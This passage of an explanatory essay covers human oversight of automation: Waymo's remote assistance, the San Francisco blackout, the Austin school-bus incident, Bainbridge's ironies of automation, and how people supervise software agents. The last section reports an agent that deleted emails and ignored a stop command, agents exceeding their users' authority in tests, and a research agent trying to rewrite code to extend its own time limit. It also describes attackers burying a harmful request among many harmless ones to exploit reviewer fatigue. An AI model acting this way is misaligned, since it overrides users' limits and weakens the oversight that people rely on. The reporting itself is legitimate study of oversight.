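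*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied robot fleets that learn from the help people give them. Its best method sends people first to robots that cannot continue, such as a humanoid that has fallen over, then to robots that are unsure, and finally to those at risk of failing. Early in training, though, it leaves fallen robots where they are so that people can instead give demonstrations that improve the whole fleet.

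The researchers measured "return on human effort", essentially the number of successful tasks per unit of human time. With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. However, the supervisors were also programs, which never tired and could switch between robots instantly. When two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks, the new method did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The robots that learned from them then seemed uncertain in situations where they needed no help.

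To study what people notice, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 novices who watched eight minutes of video of two robots working in a kitchen, living room or hallway. They scored each type of behaviour by dividing its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the time. For example, grasping would score 2 if a robot spent a tenth of the session grasping things but drew a fifth of the glances by doing so.

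Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing still scored below 1. One participant was bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again only when the robot seemed to discover a new object. Supervision by eye alone is therefore worrying, because a robot that is standing still may need help. People who watched the same setting agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but agreement across settings was much weaker, so a screen designed for a kitchen may not suit a corridor.

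The participants could not intervene, and the researchers had asked them to talk to the robots aloud, which may have changed where they looked. The study used only two robots, so it can't show how people divide their attention among 20. Zhou and colleagues mention delivery fleets on campuses and in hospitals, where one operator often watches several robots, but give no staffing ratio. Firmer numbers are available for driverless taxis.

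### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If each request took 30 seconds, then by the fan-out formula the average vehicle would have to go 21 minutes between requests for one agent to handle that many.

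The real ratio may be quite different, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment, and some of the 70 agents deal with collisions and emergency services instead of routine requests. The figures may also be out of date, since Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

These agents do not watch the vehicles continuously. They work more like a call centre, as Waymo explained in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey. His office published it with the replies of six other companies, including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). A request goes through these steps:

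1. The vehicle meets something ambiguous and asks for help, even if it could confidently proceed by itself.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The agent answers. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle.
4. The vehicle checks the advice against what it senses at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
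5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any vehicle.

The vehicle keeps driving itself, so this is remote assistance rather than teleoperation. On average it gets its answer in "a matter of seconds". Waymo also told Markey that the vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so on an ordinary day a slow answer often makes no difference. But the number of agents Waymo must have depends on the cases in which the vehicle still needs one.

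About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. The team also has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though by February nobody had used it outside training.

### What the companies would not tell a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, and his office published the resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in March. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles signal for help. Without that number, nobody outside a company can work out the neglect time of its vehicles or judge whether it has enough staff.

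Waymo's letter called the number a trade secret, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that such figures aren't comparable between firms and could mislead. Motional revealed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its requests in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This shows that its cars got better at passing such obstacles, at least relative to their other problems, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down.

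The companies did disclose some delays, which varied widely. The table gives the time that a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent, in thousandths of a second:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | None reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | None reported |
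| Zoox | None reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None reported | None reported |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but no comparable limit exists for remote assistance. The delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour. The other companies argue that their vehicles would ignore outdated advice. Markey's office doubts this, because one Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

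None of these figures includes the time a request spends waiting for a free agent. Markey had also asked about that wait, and Waymo's "matter of seconds" was an average that included the agent's reply. An average that short suggests waits are brief on a normal day, but it is little guide to how long they last when thousands of vehicles request help at once.

### A queue in numbers

An example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose each request takes an agent one minute, which is probably longer than usual for Waymo, and all 70 agents can answer every type of request. They can handle 70 × 60 = 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each of the 3,000 vehicles.

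Now suppose 6,000 requests arrive in an hour, two per vehicle. Every minute 100 come in and the agents answer 70, so the queue grows by 30. A request sent after half an hour has 900 ahead of it and waits about 13 minutes. By the end of the hour 1,800 requests are waiting, and the last one waits about 26 minutes (1,800/70).

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 3,000 an hour, the agents can clear 20 more requests per minute than arrive, so they need another hour and a half to catch up. Until then, new requests wait behind old ones unless the software puts urgent cases first.

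The result depends heavily on how long each request takes. At 20 seconds each, the same agents could handle 12,600 requests an hour and no queue would form. At three minutes each, which is plausible if an agent has to make sense of a gridlocked junction, they could handle only 1,400. The vehicle that sent the last of the 6,000 requests would then wait more than three hours.

A company can prepare for such a surge by keeping more staff on call. In the one-minute example, 100 agents would be enough, but 30 of them would have nothing to do for most of the year. The company can also take vehicles out of service, which works best before they get stuck. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more agents or moves requests to another centre.

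### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The count may include some cars more than once, because Waymo's fleet across all its cities was only twice that size two months later.

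People had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays during the blackout to a backlog of requests for remote assistance. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests spiked suddenly, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. When Waymo paused the service, it directed the cars to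 pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

All the formula's assumptions failed that day. One fire had caused most of the requests, so they were not independent. Waiting was not harmless either, because a car waiting in a junction blocks the traffic behind it, including ambulances. The agents presumably also needed more time for each case, because they had to understand a street where nothing was moving normally.

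In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the scene showed some robotaxis blocking others. An agent might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's account supports the idea that the queue was overloaded, but it leaves out how the company ranked the requests.

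Smith's larger point is that a car should wait somewhere safe. A car that pulls over has reached a minimal risk condition in the useful sense of the term, and it can wait for an hour without hurting anyone. If it instead pauses in a live traffic lane, as a human driver would not, Smith argues that it arguably doesn't belong in the category of vehicles that need no human to fall back on. Finding a good place to stop therefore matters as much as having a large staff, though a car may not find one in a street that is already jammed.

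Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few vehicles, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began to give the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. During the blackout, the cost of a question (*c* in the rule for when a robot should ask) had risen with the length of the queue, but the cars kept sending requests as if an agent were free. The remedy makes sense, but it removes a human check at junctions where the lights are out. Whether that makes these crossings more dangerous depends on how often the agents used to answer no, which Waymo has not disclosed.

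City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and acknowledged that the surge had also delayed its hotline for first responders. City officials complained of slow responses, one of which took almost an hour. They insisted that moving disabled robotaxis is not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that it had relied too much on first responders. By then it had adjusted its driving system, given its hotline staff more training and created a way to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would be able to respond faster.

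Dozens of Waymos got stranded in San Francisco again on 4 July, in heavy traffic after the fireworks (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

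## Does a person on standby catch the machine's mistakes?

A person on standby catches some of a machine's mistakes, but usually fewer when the machine has worked well for a long time and left the person little to do. This matters wherever a system relies on someone to step in. For example, the confirmation requests that Waymo's cars sent at dark junctions made crossings safer only if the agents noticed which crossings were unsafe.

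Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers often automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must notice when the automatic system fails and take over from it, which can be harder than running the process by hand. They can fail at this through inattention, poor awareness of the situation, lost skill or misplaced trust, and each needs its own remedy.

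### Falling vigilance

Laboratory studies from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at intervals, but people can copy a number without taking in what it is.

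Faults may be even rarer in a home. If the medicine robot brings the wrong box once in 1,000 errands and makes two errands a day, the woman will read labels for about 16 months, on average, before she finds a mistake.

A more reliable robot can be safer even if people check it less carefully. Suppose an older model brings the wrong tablets once in 100 errands and its user catches nine in ten of these errors, so that she takes the wrong tablets once in 1,000 errands. If a new model errs once in 1,000 errands and she catches only half the errors, she takes the wrong tablets once in 2,000. If she stopped checking altogether, the rate would be one in 1,000, the same as with the older model. But if the maker assumes that she still catches nine in ten errors when she in fact catches half, it will expect one uncaught error in 10,000 errands, a fifth of the true rate.

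### Loss of awareness

Someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has just done and what it is likely to do next. That knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and at first can act only on minimal information.

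Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, and it includes knowing what the automation is doing. Endsley, a leading researcher, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have mistaken the autopilot's mode and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times the descent rate that angle would produce.

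Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect in an experiment, reported in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. The name of the problem is a little misleading, because it also affects people who are on the loop. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision, and the system then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, since people take in less about a decision they merely receive.

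### Loss of skill

Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. After taking over, that person may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

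Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen with household humanoids. The technicians who supervise Tau's cleaning robots also steer them through laundry and bed-making, so they get plenty of practice. If the robots learn to do those chores on their own, the next technicians may take over only in emergencies and have much less practice at steering.

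### Undue trust

Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. Automation bias means giving its output too much weight relative to other evidence. Together they lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. The woman makes an error of omission if she misses a dose because the robot did not remind her, and an error of commission if she swallows the tablets it brought despite the wrong name on the box.

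Trusting the machine can be reasonable. Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then ask a person to check its decisions. The person can't repeat the computer's calculations in time, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the decision was automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check the result.

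Too little trust also causes trouble. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, the operators turned off the automatic control at night unless managers were there. In another case, a computer's help made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer's.

### Results from 18 experiments

A meta-analysis from 2014 tested whether these effects grow with the degree of automation. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two systems. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the task or took on later stages, for instance by choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

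The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. Three conditions form three pairs. If the more automated system does better in two of them and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The averages were as follows:

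| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, τ was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, and zero for workload. The trade-off was starker in a study of a simulated robot arm by Li, Wickens and colleagues, where τ was 1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness, the strongest values possible.

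The damage seemed greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that a medicine robot that lists the two boxes due this morning would keep the woman more alert than one that picks a box for her. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments.

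The main result has weaknesses too. Only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown showed the expected decline. Most participants were students. Rankings don't measure the size of an effect, so a τ of −0.34 could reflect a delay of half a second or half a minute.

More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee. A hospital ward with ten robots may be such a system. The meta-analysis is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size in a particular workplace.

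The 18 experiments also revealed no safe medium level of automation. Each step up seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that researchers had assumed a medium level would bring most of the benefits and keep people sufficiently involved.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting findings about drivers who supervise a partly self-driving car. Some studies found that these drivers looked away from the road much more often, but others did not. Some found that the drivers' mental workload moved away from a suitable level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

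The 2026 experiment by Jiang and colleagues with a four-legged robot explorer fits Bainbridge's advice about alarms. People found supervision most tiring when the robot sent no alerts and they had to notice trouble themselves. The experiment does not show how well they would have coped if alerts they had come to rely on had failed.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In one incident in Texas, the machine had stopped correctly and the person made the mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate carmakers.

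At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The events then unfolded in this order:

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
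3. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

The Waymo was behaving correctly until the agent answered its request. Many safety policies recommend putting a human in the loop, as this request did, but here the human check introduced the error. It is less certain that the car would have stayed put without an answer, since Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies.

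The usual problems of long monitoring don't obviously explain the mistake, because agents wait for requests rather than watch one car for hours. The agent may have lacked context, like a plant operator who has just walked into the control room. The prompt also combined two questions, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The passing cars may have made it look as if the signals were off. These explanations are all guesses.

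Two press reports went further than the evidence. Shepardson (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the board had not made that finding. The agent's answer was wrong, but the board was still working out the probable cause, which could include the wording of the prompt, the picture on the agent's screen, the agent's training or the car's software.

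Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, which makes a missing American licence less likely, since the Waymo agents who may hold only a local licence are overseas. Waymo's typical delay within the United States is too short to matter much for a stationary bus, though an unusually bad connection that morning could still have played a part.

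The incident also differs from an earlier software fault. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then set off too early because the software wrongly concluded that the cars were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared with an August 2025 software release. Waymo corrected it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

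Violations continued after the correction. The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the correction complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

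The number of these incidents that involved a remote agent is not public. The NTSB lists the Austin case as an ongoing investigation. The safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he warned against guessing the root cause before then.

### Keeping people informed and in practice

Better displays may not solve this problem. A screen can show the values a process should have at each moment, or the label the robot has read next to a photograph of the box. But Bainbridge pointed out that people will not watch a screen closely if the system almost never fails, and that a display suited to normal work can hide an abnormal event. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a growing fault can conceal it until nobody can control it. The 2014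 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the trade-off, though it included too few studies to rule this out.

To maintain their skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice at work. She argued from how skills and memory work and reported no trial that compared operators with and without regular manual control.

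To counter undue trust, trainers can let people experience the machine's failures before they depend on it. An experiment published in 2008 found that this training affects how people perform with automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it, so the problem may be smaller among people who have had such training than among the participants in those experiments.

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In an early version from 1979, the computer took over decisions when an operator steering by hand had one other task waiting, or when an operator using an autopilot had three. The evidence for such schemes is better than for displays, but the results depend on the task. One experiment, relevant to jobs such as air traffic control, found that people adapted better when the automation took over gathering information or carrying out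 actions than when it took over analysis and decisions. Switching tasks also creates a risk, because people who don't know which tasks the computer currently has may neglect one that it has already handed back.

### Guarding the step that cannot be undone

A designer can also leave the last, irreversible step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested this in a task where pilots found and attacked targets. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots then responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. This supports leaving the final step to a person, but the evidence is about alertness and does not show that the pilots would have caught a wrongly identified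 target. The woman in the flat already has this kind of control if the robot hands her the box and she takes the tablets herself.

In Austin, a person had in effect approved the irreversible step, which was driving past the bus. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, and Aurora says its driverless trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a way to do so. The incident shows that this protection can fail. A car can reject advice that clearly contradicts what it senses, but this one may have requested help with the signals because its own reading of them was uncertain. In that case, it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

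Bayes' rule shows how cautious the car should be. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer one time in 20, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

The probability that the bus is still loading children is now 50 per cent. The car should wait, since waiting takes only a few seconds and driving on could kill a child. A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability to 5 per cent, which is still high when a child could die. If the car had been only 70 per cent sure at the start, one "No" would lower the probability to 11 per cent, and two would lower it to less than 1 per cent.

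A sensible policy would therefore let the car accept a "Yes" at once, because it leads to a stop, but require a second opinion before acting on a "No". The arithmetic supporting this policy holds only if the two agents err independently. They may not if both see the same blurred picture, read the same ambiguous prompt or know each other's answers. A second agent who sees a different camera view and gets a plainer question, such as "Is the stop arm out?", would be a better check.

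## How do people oversee software assistants that act for them?

Experienced users oversee software assistants mostly by setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan and checking the result. They seldom watch the work. The Waymo agent in Austin had to answer one question about one bus, but a software assistant may ask its user for approval dozens of times in an hour. Data from 2026 suggest that people approve nearly all of these requests and miss most of the dangerous ones.

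Suppose the daughter of the woman in the flat asks an assistant to book a weekend in Lisbon, with a flight and two nights in a hotel, for at most 600 euros. The assistant opens travel websites, compares fares, fills in forms and pays with her card.

### No body to stop

The assistant is a situated agent because its next step depends on what it encounters. The fare may rise while it compares hotels, or a website may unexpectedly require a passport number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats such an assistant as a system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the language model, E is the environment it acts in, and U is the user or institution that gives the assistant authority. H is the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and passwords and determines when the assistant must ask for approval. A different harness can change what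 the assistant does even if the model stays the same. Like a bystander near a robot, the hotel may suffer from a mistaken booking without having agreed to deal with an assistant.

People have several seconds to notice that a robot is carrying the wrong box across a room, but the assistant can complete and submit a form faster than the daughter can read it, in a browser window she may not have open. She can often undo its mistakes, for example by cancelling a hotel room or restoring a deleted file from a backup, but she can't take back a sent email or recover a non-refundable fare. The AI company Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). At that rate, a task of 125 actions would include one irreversible action on average, which in the Lisbon booking would probably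 be the payment.

Stopping the assistant can also be harder than pressing a button on a robot's back. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and her instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and carried on after she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer where it was operating. A "stop" typed to an assistant is only another message to the model, so a user also needs a way to shut down the program or cut off its access to her accounts.

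Cases like Yue's have occurred in tests. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of several thousand test runs.

### Where the user can step in

The daughter has six opportunities to control or review the booking:

| Opportunity | What it can catch | What it can miss |
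|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions beforehand | A total above 600 euros | A cheap flight on the wrong weekend |
| Agreeing a plan | The wrong weekend, or a hotel far from the centre | A replacement flight the assistant picks when the first sells out |
| Approving single steps | A misspelt name on the payment page | The same misspelling, if it comes in the fortieth request and she no longer reads them |
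| Watching live | An assistant that keeps reloading the same page | Steps too fast to follow, and everything that happens while she is in a meeting |
| Interrupting | Any further bookings after she notices a mistake | The fare it has already paid |
| Reviewing afterwards | The wrong hotel, while she can still cancel it | A non-refundable ticket |

Permissions are the only one of the six that can work without her attention during or after the task, but this depends on who enforces them. If she types "spend no more than 600 euros", the assistant has to remember the limit and respect it. Yue's agent lost a limit of this kind. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the AI Scientist, a program that automates research, tried to change one. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to rewrite the code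 to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A prepaid card with 600 euros on it would cap the spending even if the assistant forgot the limit or tried to change it.

Interrupting an assistant can leave a task half done. If the daughter stops it between the two payments, she will have a flight to Lisbon but no place to stay.

### How developers supervise their agents

Software developers were the first to use software agents heavily, so most of the evidence comes from them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 16 of whom used agents several times a week. The interviews covered what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the paper identifies four kinds of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review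 afterwards.

All the developers saw a need to constrain their agents, but their effort varied widely. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another just used the default settings. Many put more effort into planning. They drafted a design with the agent, argued with it about the details and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

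The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and agents finished them quickly. The few people who spotted trouble midway often found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. The interviews took place before agents routinely worked for hours, and a quick look at the end is a much weaker check on such long tasks.

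The developers discussed reviewing an agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. They found its code slower to read than their own, and whenever it fixed one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

To save time, some developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the Lisbon case, the daughter would be using the first shortcut if she approved a plan for a refundable ticket but didn't check which ticket the assistant bought.

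Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and interviews can't measure how many errors got through. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes similar habits among other software practitioners. They decided how closely to watch an agent based on the risk, the difficulty of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because there was too much to read.

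### An experiment on the live web

Computer-use agents operate websites and programs by clicking and typing, much as a person does. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise such agents on live websites to compare four strategies, which differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

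The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy was based on a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. No strategy was rated best by participants on every measure.

So a plan helps mainly by preventing mistakes. It can keep the assistant from booking the wrong weekend, but if the airline's website adds travel insurance by default, the daughter may be no more likely to notice than she would have been without a plan. From participants' comments, Chen and colleagues concluded that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that called for their judgement. On the payment page, a screen that shows the passenger's name, the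 total and the words "no refund" gives her more to judge than a "continue?" prompt that looks like every other one.

The timing of confirmation requests also matters. Ou describes a study that asked people to confirm just before irreversible steps. Tasks took 13.54 per cent less time, and 81 per cent of participants preferred this to confirming everything or only at the end. These results don't show that people caught more errors.

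### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presented. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also by Anthropic, describes approval fatigue, in which people have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

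Neither figure measures how well people check. If 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent, and people may reject a plan as part of negotiating it. Measuring how often people catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

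Fatigue was only part of the problem. Even early in a session, when they were fresh, testers blocked only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5 per cent. An assistant that asked the daughter only once, at the payment, would spare her the fatigue, but she might still approve the payment carelessly.

The human check also added little to the automated one. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the two checks would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier alone.

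These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them, so they were probably less careful than a developer guarding a company's live database. But developers had already been avoiding permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

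In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. The classifier now approves or blocks each action, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the Lisbon trip, a similar check might stop a payment to a suspicious website, but it could not tell that the daughter meant the following weekend if she had never said so.

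*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that software has to ration. On this view, sending more requests to a tired person can make the system less safe. Attackers can also exploit this limited attention by triggering many harmless requests and hiding a harmful one among them.

### The case that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. In their account, a user must judge every step the agent takes while trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts approving them quickly, out of habit. She also loses skill for lack of practice, like the plant operators Bainbridge described. Her careless approvals may then become training feedback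 for the next model, which would reinforce the problem.

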